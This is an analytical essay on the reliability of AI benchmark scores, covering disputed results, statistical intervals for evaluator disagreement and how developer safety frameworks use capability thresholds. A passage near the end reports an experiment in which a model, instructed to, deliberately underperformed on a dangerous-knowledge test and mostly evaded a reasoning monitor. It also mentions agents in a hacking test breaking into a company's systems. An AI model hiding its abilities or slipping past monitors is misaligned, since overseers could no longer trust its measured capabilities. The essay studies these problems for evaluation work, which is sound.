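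OpenAI had disclosed part of the explanation. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said at the announcement that the figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a great deal of computing on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch AI used a newer edition of the benchmark, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* adds that the December model was a prerelease version. The two scores therefore differed in the model, the amount of computing and the set of questions.

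A similar gap appeared with the smaller o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment in which Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, but added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

OpenAI's role in the benchmark raised suspicions of something worse. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and that Epoch AI did not communicate this clearly enough. Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the time of the o3 announcement, so mathematicians wrote problems without knowing who might see them. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. It agreed only verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept back a set that OpenAI had not seen.

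No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, and the 10% score is weak evidence that it didn't, since a model trained on the answers should have done better. The main fault was that OpenAI led with the 25% score, which came from a system that customers could not buy, and many people took it for the product's score. For a safety assessment, though, the 25% was the more useful number, because it showed what this kind of model could do with more computing.

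Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the benchmark's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Scores from before and after the update are not comparable. The page now states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and it gives the full prompt and token limits. The model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and a missing answer scores zero.

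The hardest tier now has 43 problems, two of them public. Each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 points, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means it missed one.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before releasing Llama 4.

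If all 27 variants were equally good and their ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants did differ in quality, some of the top one's lead would be real, and choosing it would be ordinary product development. But the site did not guarantee that developers could use the leaderboard version through the model's public interface.

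Private testing also gave developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts and votes, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained a model on different amounts of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. A developer with more data could therefore improve its model's rank without making the model better at anything else.

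The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and began investigating because one of those models seemed to appear in too few contests. They asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, suggesting a maximum of three.

Arena's organisers promised in December 2024 to show models to voters at consistent rates, but the researchers still saw disparities afterwards.

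### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 cover about 40 tests but don't include a Chatbot Arena rating. Footnotes explain many of the choices described so far. OpenAI states that it ran ARC-AGI-3 through its own interface with two settings changed, and it prints an instruction it added for one coding benchmark. It also warns that ChatGPT may perform slightly differently because its system prompt and tools differ from those in the tests.

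One footnote concerns a hacking test built from 20 recent vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and says Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The table still shows 5.5%, which makes Astra's score about seven times Sol's. With 11.5%, it would be a little over three times Sol's.

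According to another note, the scores are "the maximum at any effort", which can overstate them slightly, just as picking the best Arena variant does. OpenAI's tables don't show which effort level produced each score or give a margin of error. Reporting the maximum makes sense for estimating what a model can do, but it makes a comparison unfair if the rival models got only one try.

Many of the rivals' scores had already been published. Marie noticed that OpenAI's Claude figures for Humanity's Last Exam match Anthropic's exactly. Copying is common, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards. Anthropic ran most of the tests of its own model. Copying a rival's best published score can be fairer than rerunning its model in an unfamiliar scaffold, but the resulting table combines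 results from several experiments.

There is some evidence that OpenAI published its results selectively. It led with the 99.9% and did not mention the 62.7% from the standard harness. EconoTimes (2026) notes that it also gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of paid work in 44 occupations. GDPval is relevant because OpenAI's president called the launch the start of an "AGI era" and the company defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. The missing score isn't necessarily bad, and OpenAI did publish results it could have left out, including 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

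The choice of benchmarks probably matters more than any single omission. OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that on Epoch AI's combined index, Astra leads overall with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but trails it in software engineering, 164 to 167. The two rankings can differ even if neither company misreported a score.

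Outsiders can rerun public benchmarks, but OpenAI's tables also include internal tests of design, data science and database work, and outsiders cannot see the questions in those. Ganhotra argues that such tests should meet the same standard as public leaderboards and come with a record of how the developer checked the tasks and looked for leaks.

### When a low score is worth more

A high score on a general benchmark helps sell a model, but a high score on a dangerous-capability test can delay its release or restrict its use. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The Next Web (2026) reports that the model's hacking ability had already delayed its release. At launch, Astra refused advanced security work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate users.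 Anthropic accepted that Fable 5.1's safeguards would also block some harmless requests.

So a developer may gain from a low score on such a test. This is an inference from the costs. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that a developer can still report a result that costs it money. Cybersecurity may be an exception, because customers who defend networks will also pay for a model with hacking skill. OpenAI advertised Astra's 100% on ExploitBench near the top of its announcement. There is no comparable market for a model's ability to help make a biological weapon.

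A developer could get a low score without falsifying anything, by using a small token budget, a basic scaffold or a rule that counts refusals as failures. Each is a normal choice on some benchmark. The developer might not notice the effect, because people look for faults when a result disappoints them. OpenAI investigated its poor ARC-AGI-3 scores because they didn't fit what it knew of the model, and found two settings that tripled them. A low score on a weapons test is good news, so the same fault could easily go unnoticed there, which is one reason some people propose having outsiders run these tests.

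The developer also has to interpret high scores. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are sound, but they would apply equally to a low score obtained from simulated people, which a developer has less reason to question.

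## How to trace a disagreement and report it as an interval

Evaluators who look for faults only when a score disappoints them will miss the faults that make a model look safe. It is better to run the same checks on welcome and unwelcome results, starting with those that take the least effort.

In an invented example, five evaluators, A to E, each run the same model once on the same 200 questions. They report scores of 58, 62, 66, 71 and 73%. The mean is 66% and the standard deviation is 6.2 points.

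Chance is unlikely to explain this much spread. Repeated runs of GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of about the same size, have a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. Even if the standard deviation here were 3.3 points, the full standard error of a 66% score on 200 questions, the scores would spread this widely less than 1% of the time. The configurations probably differ in some way that affects the scores, and A and E are the best pair to compare first because they are 15 points apart.

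### Checks that need no new runs

A and E should first confirm that they tested the same model. A name such as "latest" can point to different weights from month to month, so Verma advises evaluators to record a fixed version and to reject any run that lists only a movable label. The host may also serve a compressed copy of the weights to save memory. In Verma's comparison, a compressed Qwen3-14B solved five fewer of 164 programming problems than the original, while its scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than a point. The five-problem difference could be chance, and a compressed Mistral-7B showed no such loss, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction. If A and E used different versions, they measured different models, and both scores may be right.

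They should also trace each score back to the evaluation run that produced it. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Two tables may therefore agree because they repeat the same measurement, and the evaluator who can explain a score may not be the one who published it.

Next, A and E compare the identifiers of the questions they used. Comparing the benchmark's name and the number of questions isn't enough, because benchmark authors correct and replace questions. If the identifiers differ, A and E can recalculate both scores on the questions they share. If the gap disappears, it came from the other questions. In this example, the lists match.

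The evaluators then put their recorded settings side by side. Let's say A limited each reply to 4,000 tokens and accepted only answers in the form "Answer: C", while E allowed 32,000 tokens and accepted any clear statement of the letter. A also used a temperature of 0 and E a temperature of 1. Any of these differences could be the cause, but the records alone don't show which. Nor would identical records prove that the setups were identical, since evaluators rarely write down everything. In Verma's tests, switching between two versions of the code for one part of the model's arithmetic changed the text of 39 to 55% of replies. Most evaluators would not think to record that choice. (Different text often leads to the same answer, so this is not a measure of how far the scores moved.)

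The last check that needs no new runs is to score both sets of saved outputs with one extractor. The evaluators should first test the extractor on a hand-marked sample that includes some replies the original programs couldn't read. In the example, A's score rises from 58% to 63% and E's stays at 73%, so answer extraction accounts for 5 of the 15 points. The evaluators could have stopped searching if A's score had risen to 73%, or ruled out extraction if neither score had moved.

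### Comparing results question by question

After re-scoring, A has 126 correct answers and E has 146. From those totals alone, the two could disagree on as few as 20 questions or as many as 128. In this example, the saved results show that they disagree on 36.

| | E right | E wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 118 | 8 |
| A wrong | 28 | 46 |

If both configurations gave the model the same chance of answering each question correctly, the 36 disagreements would tend to split evenly. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would happen about once in 800 times.

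This is a paired comparison. It is more sensitive than a comparison of two averages because it removes the differences in difficulty that both evaluators faced. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(paired) = √( SE(A)² + SE(E)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(E) × r )

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. Here the separate standard errors are 3.4 and 3.1 points and r is 0.61, so the paired standard error is 2.9 points. Ignoring the pairing would give 4.6. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap is then about 4 to 16 points, instead of 1 to 19. Both intervals treat the 200 questions as a sample from a larger set of similar ones.

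Five evaluators make ten pairs. Even if all five setups were equivalent, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm more than a quarter of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models on shared questions and corrects for the number of comparisons. The same calculation works for several configurations of one model.

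The direction of the disagreements also helps identify their cause. Some faults can only make correct answers wrong, so fixing them changes answers in only one direction. When Verma raised a model's output limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens on 512 mathematics problems, 197 wrong answers became right and no right answer became wrong. Raising the limit again, to 4,096 tokens, changed only seven of 1,319 final answers, none for the better. Disagreements split equally between the two directions suggest chance, or a setting that helps on some questions and hurts on others.

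A and E read the replies to the 36 disputed questions and find that A's output limit cut off its replies to 22 of the 28 questions that only E got right. The eight questions that only A got right show no pattern and could be due to chance.

A single changed answer is weaker evidence of a difference between setups when the model is inconsistent on that question. NIST gives the example of two sets of questions from a reasoning benchmark, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. The models it tested averaged roughly 83% on both, but they were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question, so a changed answer on a logic question is weaker evidence. Evaluators who ask each question several times can compare success rates instead of single answers.

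Evaluators may also want to make this comparison when their totals agree. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions and estimated how much of each model's score came from a tendency to do well on questions with a particular kind of correct answer. Two models' totals were only 14 questions apart, but removing that estimated contribution moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions. The study compared different models, but two configurations of one model could also reach similar totals for different reasons.

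### Changing one setting at a time

New runs cost the most, so A and E should use them only for the remaining explanations. When A reruns the test with E's output limit and changes nothing else, its score rises from 63% to 71%, so the limit accounts for about 8 points of the gap. The remaining 2 points are a typical difference between two single runs, so testing the temperature too would probably not be worth the money.

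If A can afford to repeat only some questions, it should repeat all 36 disputed ones under both limits and compare the results. Repeating only the 28 that E alone got right would exaggerate the effect, because some of A's failures were bad luck and would turn into successes under the old limit too.

The split between 5 points for extraction and 8 for the output limit also depends on the order of the checks. If A had raised the limit first and kept its strict extractor, the extractor might have rejected some of the newly completed answers, and the limit's measured effect would have been smaller. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends a factorial design, which tests every combination, to measure such interactions. Three settings with two options each need eight runs, compared with four for changing them one at a time. A smaller check is to run E's setup with A's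 output limit. If E's score falls by about 8 points, the interaction is probably small.

### What missing records leave open

All of this depends on what the evaluators saved.

| Missing record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | Whether both evaluators tested the same model |
| Result for each question | Whether the runs failed on the same questions |
| Full outputs | Whether the model was wrong, ran out of tokens or gave an answer the extractor couldn't read |
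| Settings | Which differences to test in new runs |
| Failed requests and retries | Whether the host lowered the score |

A new run can't always replace missing records. If A had kept only its total and then got 71% on a second run, nobody could tell why the first run gave 58%. The host might have fixed a fault in the meantime, or A might have unknowingly changed a setting. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't run it.

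Incomplete records are common. Verma cites Pape and colleagues' survey of about 9,000 machine-learning papers whose authors had run language models on their own machines. Among the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the software that ran the model.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of any judge's decisions, and to record the model version, the host, the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. These records are enough for another evaluator to repeat the test. Reproducing the original output word for word would, according to Verma, also require the order in which requests reached the machine and the state of its stored data, but few disputes about scores need that.

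### The average score and the next evaluator's score

Evaluators often lack the records or money to trace every gap, but they can still report how far apart their scores are. Statisticians would calculate two easily confused intervals from the five original scores.

A confidence interval for the mean estimates where the average would settle if a very large number of similar evaluators ran the test. With n scores and a standard deviation s, it is

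mean ± t × s / √n

The multiplier t comes from a standard table and is larger when there are fewer scores, because a few scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For five scores and 95% confidence it is 2.78, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. The interval is 66 ± 2.78 × 6.2 / √5, or about 58 to 74%.

A prediction interval estimates what one more evaluator would report. The next score could miss the calculated mean for two reasons. Evaluators differ from one another, which contributes a variance of s², and the mean of five scores is itself uncertain, which contributes s²/5. Adding the two gives

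mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

This is 66 ± 2.78 × 6.2 × √1.2, or about 47 to 85%.

If 20 evaluators had produced the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to 63–69%, but the prediction interval would still run from 53 to 79%. This would give a precise average, but a single evaluator's score could still be far from it. Anyone with one published score who wants to know what another team would have found needs the prediction interval. Quoting the confidence interval instead would make the evaluators seem to agree far more than they do.

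Both formulas assume that the five evaluators are independent draws from some larger group, and that scores in that group follow a bell curve. The choice of evaluators can break the first assumption. Two evaluators who use the same code library may share its faults, so they provide less information than two who wrote their own code. A journalist who picks five evaluators because they disagree will get an interval that is too wide.

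Good practice can also make the interval too narrow. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published score and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty host, but if an evaluator looks for faults only until the scores match, the result is no longer an independent measurement.

Evaluators should correct known faults before calculating either interval. The repairs described above raise A's score from 58% to 71%. The mean becomes 68.6%, the standard deviation falls to 4.5 points, and the prediction interval narrows to about 55–82%. If A had kept no logs, nobody could have identified the fault, and the 58% would have stayed in the calculation and kept the interval wider.

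Neither interval covers the possibility that a different 200 questions would have been easier or harder, because all five evaluators used the same ones. The statistical report by Keller and colleagues, which NIST published in February 2026, addresses both this problem and variation between attempts. Its method estimates the model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and is usually more precise than a simple average. It requires extra assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. The method could also include differences between evaluators, but only if someone collected results from several of them.

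### Why safety reports should include intervals

If C were the developer and its safety report were the only one published, readers would see a score of 66% with the usual 95% interval of 59 to 73%. The calculation is correct, but the interval reflects only the choice of questions and the variation between runs. It would badly mislead anyone who took it as the range of results other evaluators might get, because the prediction interval for those results is nearly three times as wide.

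Many published intervals may be too narrow even for what they are meant to cover. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software produces standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting them would require multiplying them by 1.7 to 2.5.

The interval's width is especially important in safety frameworks because developers have to judge whether a model is close to a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers should account for statistical uncertainty and context when they analyze capability assessments, and should consider whether a model close to a threshold needs deeper testing. A score 8 points below the threshold is reassuring if evaluators usually differ by 1 or 2 points, but not if they usually differ by 6.

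Requiring developers to report the spread would also limit selective reporting. Without such a rule, a developer that tried five configurations and got the five scores in the example could publish only the 58% and still describe its setup accurately. If it had to report every configuration it tried, readers would also see the 73%.

Knowing where the spread comes from also helps evaluators decide what to spend money on. In the example, run-to-run variation of 1.5 points accounts for only about 6% of the variance, so even if each evaluator averaged an unlimited number of runs, the standard deviation between them would fall only from 6.2 to about 6.0 points. Adding questions can help just as little. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank the underlying models, on a scale where 1 means perfect reliability. On Online Mind2Web, the test of using websites, the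 figure was 0.148. An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it only to 0.153, because most of the uncertainty came from the small number of scaffolds. The paper also found that the scores, which thresholds depend on, were less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark.

### Objections to reported intervals

With only five evaluators, the width of the prediction interval is itself a rough guess, because their standard deviation of 6.2 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 3.7 to 17.8. With only two evaluators, the interval can be too wide to be useful. Scores of 58% and 73% alone would give an interval from about −100% to 231%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* had the same problem, since most of its benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. Its estimate of how closely two scaffolds would agree when ranking models on Online Mind2Web was 0.151, with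 a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

When there are so few scores, a report should list them all. Readers can then estimate how likely the next score is to fall outside the range without assuming a bell curve. If six evaluators are interchangeable, each has a one-in-six chance of having the highest score and the same chance of having the lowest. The sixth evaluator's score therefore has a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first five, here 58 to 73%. A range would need scores from 39 evaluators to have a 95% chance of containing the next one.

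A single evaluator can also measure part of the spread by varying its own setup. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes how to estimate from a few trials how much a system's performance varies across configurations, such as prompt templates. This costs much less than hiring four more evaluators, although one team's variations will probably be more alike than five teams' independent choices.

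A second objection is that evaluators don't choose settings at random, so it isn't clear what larger group the five represent. Adding ten more likelihood configurations to the two in Parupudi's fragility grid would change a model's average over the grid, even though the model hadn't changed. Similarly, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that the effects of different agent harnesses don't average out to zero, so testing a model on more benchmarks, each with its own harness, won't remove the bias.

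Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a warning from NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark evaluations that prompt format and the task environment "may introduce random or systematic variations" that a statistical analysis may not cover. Rewordings of a prompt are close enough to random draws for an interval to be useful, but output limits are not, because a low limit mostly pushes scores down.

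When a known setting causes the difference, the report should give a separate score for each setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 under two different setups, and the average of 81.3% matches neither result. An interval is better for reporting the variation that remains after evaluators have separated out the settings they understand.

The most serious objection is that the top of an interval from weak tests is not an upper bound on what a model can do. If all five evaluators used a small token budget, the 47 to 85% interval would only cover what another evaluator with a small budget is likely to find. Several teams running GPT-5.6 Sol with ARC-AGI-3's standard harness would probably have agreed on a score near 8%, but their narrow interval would not have included OpenAI's score, which was three times as high.

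A developer therefore can't use the interval to claim that the model's ability is at most 85%. A single score has the same limitation and makes it less obvious. The objection is a good reason to describe the elicitation effort next to the interval, but not to omit the interval.

### The minimum a report should disclose

The recommendations from Verma, NAAIMES and the NIST draft overlap a good deal. Together with the problems described so far, they suggest that a safety report should give at least the following for each test:

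- the exact model version, the host, the dates of the runs, and whether safeguards were on
- the benchmark version and question identifiers, with any questions left out and the reason
- the prompts, sampling settings, reasoning effort and output limit, and the share of outputs that reached the limit
- for agents, the scaffold, tools, token budget, time limit and computing resources
- the extraction and scoring rules, the share of unreadable answers, and how the evaluator counted errors and refusals
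- the number of attempts per question and how the evaluator combined them
- every configuration tried, with its score, and which questions the evaluator used for tuning
- the result of each attempt at each question
- an interval, with a statement of whether it covers variation between runs, questions, configurations or evaluators
- the source of any score that the developer did not measure itself.

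Most of this takes little effort if the software writes the record at the start of the run. Verma warns that a record put together afterwards may leave out the setting that changed the score. NAAIMES leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize. Saving the full outputs is a strong candidate, because the evaluator can re-score them at any time but may never be able to produce them again.

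Developers probably leave out per-question results more often than any other item. According to Princeton University's comment, the NIST draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting these results alongside the totals and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The guidance is voluntary.

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything from a dangerous-capability test, since the questions may describe steps towards a weapon and the model's best answers would be even more dangerous. But a paired comparison requires only an ID for each question and a mark for right or wrong. Parupudi released this kind of record, and anyone can use it to recalculate every number in the paper in about ten seconds. A developer could publish the marks and give the questions and outputs to a government body or another trusted evaluator. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the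 withheld files, a short code calculated from their contents, so that an auditor who saw the files later could check that nobody had altered them.

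## What current safety frameworks assume about measured capability

A full record lets outsiders reconstruct a score. Whether that score changes how a developer treats its model depends on the developer's safety framework, and frameworks differ in how much they rely on any one measurement.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the rules for Google DeepMind's models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is at version 3.4. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has a safety chapter that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act.

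| Framework | Whose results count | Configuration | When results conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own, plus outside tests in some cases | Highest settings, few refusals, best available scaffold | An internal group weighs all the evidence and company leaders decide |
| Google | Its own, plus outside tests where appropriate | Scaffold and computing power suited to the threat | Further analysis, partly subjective |
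| Anthropic | Its own, plus other evidence it gathers | No decisive test fixed in advance | The company must make a strong argument |
| EU Code | The developer's and usually an independent evaluator's | At least state-of-the-art elicitation | The developer decides after allowing a safety margin |

In all four frameworks, people at the developer make the final judgment, but scores often determine whether they investigate further.

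### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model at the High level could give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help. Such a model needs safeguards even during development.

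OpenAI's framework commits the company to testing something close to an attacker's best effort. Testers should use the model's highest settings, the "best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they should also try further training, since attackers could do that too. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. It promises to account for this uncertainty but doesn't quantify it in points.

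OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an indicative threshold for each in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive" of slower, more realistic tests, such as expert attacks or a laboratory trial. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

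A high automated score brings more scrutiny. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may end the process there, even though OpenAI regards the scores as only a lower bound on capability. A faulty extractor or a small token budget would do the most damage at this step, because it could lower the scores enough to avoid that scrutiny. The group can still ask for a deep dive, but it would need some reason to doubt the scores.

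OpenAI (2026) sets a more cautious rule for unclear cases in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety margins". For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

OpenAI adds that some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, although passing them doesn't prove that it has. This is hard to reconcile with treating scores as a lower bound on capability, unless the test is much easier than the real task. If a model can't answer basic questions about a laboratory procedure after a serious attempt at elicitation, it probably can't guide a novice through it. But if a model fails a long and realistic test, it might have passed with a better scaffold.

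### Trigger scores for biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the trigger scores for four laboratory troubleshooting tests that serve as indicators of the High level in biology. Three triggers are estimates of the 80th percentile among human experts. The fourth is the score experts would get by always choosing their most common answer.

OpenAI reports two scores for Astra on each test. One of them, the adjusted score, counts refusals as successes so that safety training doesn't lower the model's measured capability.

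| Test | Questions | Trigger score (%) | Astra (%) | Astra, adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (published procedures) | 108 | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra reaches the trigger depends on how refusals are scored. The two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers out of 60. Astra is 17 points below the trigger if those 16 count as wrong and 10 points above it if they count as successes. Excluding them would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the trigger.

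The adjusted score, which OpenAI calls a conservative upper bound, is an upper bound only on the effect of refusals. A better prompt or tool might have corrected some of the wrong answers. The adjustment would have been largely unnecessary if OpenAI had used a version of the model that rarely refuses, as intended under its framework. OpenAI did use such a version for some of its Critical-level tests.

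Three of the four adjusted scores are above their triggers. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, while noting that laboratory trials might change that conclusion. But OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative and is considering retiring them, which would leave one result above its trigger and one below. The test with the score below its trigger has only 108 questions, so its adjusted score of 45.4% has a 95% interval of about 36 to 55%, which includes the 54% trigger. The interval would be somewhat narrower if OpenAI averaged several runs.

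The triggers are estimates too. For the virology test, OpenAI took the 78th percentile of 36 virologists, 30.8%, and rounded it to 31%. For TroubleshootingBench it tested 12 experts, so the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best person's score, and another 12 experts could have produced a quite different score. This uncertainty would matter for a model within a few points of a trigger, but it hardly matters for Astra, whose adjusted scores are 32 and 27 points above these triggers.

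For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI is retiring two of its three older tests and has added three new ones. Astra was below the indicative threshold on all four tests in the new set. In one, the model learns from data on 5,000 variants of a virus's outer shell and predicts how well 1,100 others will package genetic material. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. A simple existing model scores 0.288, and OpenAI has provisionally set the threshold at 0.600 on the advice of experts. It expects to change both its methods and its thresholds as it learns more.

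All these scores reflect a model's capability only if the model is trying. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret.

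Astra underperformed in the experiment because it was instructed to, so the result doesn't suggest that it held back on the biology tests. But the framework's remedies for a model holding back are to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to use a conservative upper bound based on results where the model didn't hold back. Both are difficult if the developer can't tell which results those are.

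### The Astra decision

OpenAI's decision about Astra's hacking ability depended less on trigger scores. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

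A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level.

OpenAI acted before it had proof, pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates that monitoring required about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

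Some of the delay had another cause. Agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. Astra was not involved in the break-in. Because the two events overlapped, the length of the delay doesn't measure how much time OpenAI lost by acting on an uncertain result.

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This is stricter than what OpenAI did in August. It kept working on Astra under its new controls, and the 7 August announcement did not present those controls as meeting that standard. Perhaps OpenAI considered them sufficient, or perhaps it thought the halt applied only after a firm finding. The second explanation would fit poorly with its practice of treating a threshold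 as crossed when it can't rule this out. A framework that permits action on uncertain evidence should also specify which precautions apply while the evidence remains uncertain.

OpenAI published the firm finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had been in the training data, so it built the test of 20 recent Chrome vulnerabilities described earlier. During that test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

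These demonstrations are stronger evidence than either benchmark score. A lower bound is enough to prove that a model has an ability, and a working attack through a previously unknown flaw can't result from a leaked answer or a lenient answer extractor. It was still unclear how to apply the definition. Its first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes success against a browser and an operating system, so someone had to judge whether those counted as "many".

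The published benchmark results came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI offers for defensive security work, not from the default product. That configuration is sensible for a capability threshold because the default product's safeguards would have lowered the score, and the purpose of the test was to decide how strong those safeguards needed to be.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the finding (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). If the company had waited for the firm finding before tightening security, it would have developed a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. This is a good argument for acting when a threshold can't be ruled out, but one justified alarm is little evidence of how many false alarms the same rule would produce.

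By then OpenAI had decided to rewrite the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it describes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

### Google's adjustable alert thresholds

Google's main capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its safety framework added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that may appear at a lower level of ability. Google sets alert thresholds for Critical levels to flag models that might reach them before the next full assessment. These alert thresholds can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information.

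Google's safety buffer has to cover progress between tests as well as measurement error. If models gain ten points between assessments, a model just below an alert threshold set five points under the danger level would pass that level by the next assessment, even if every score were exact. Google may change the threshold or test more often if rapid progress makes the buffer too small.

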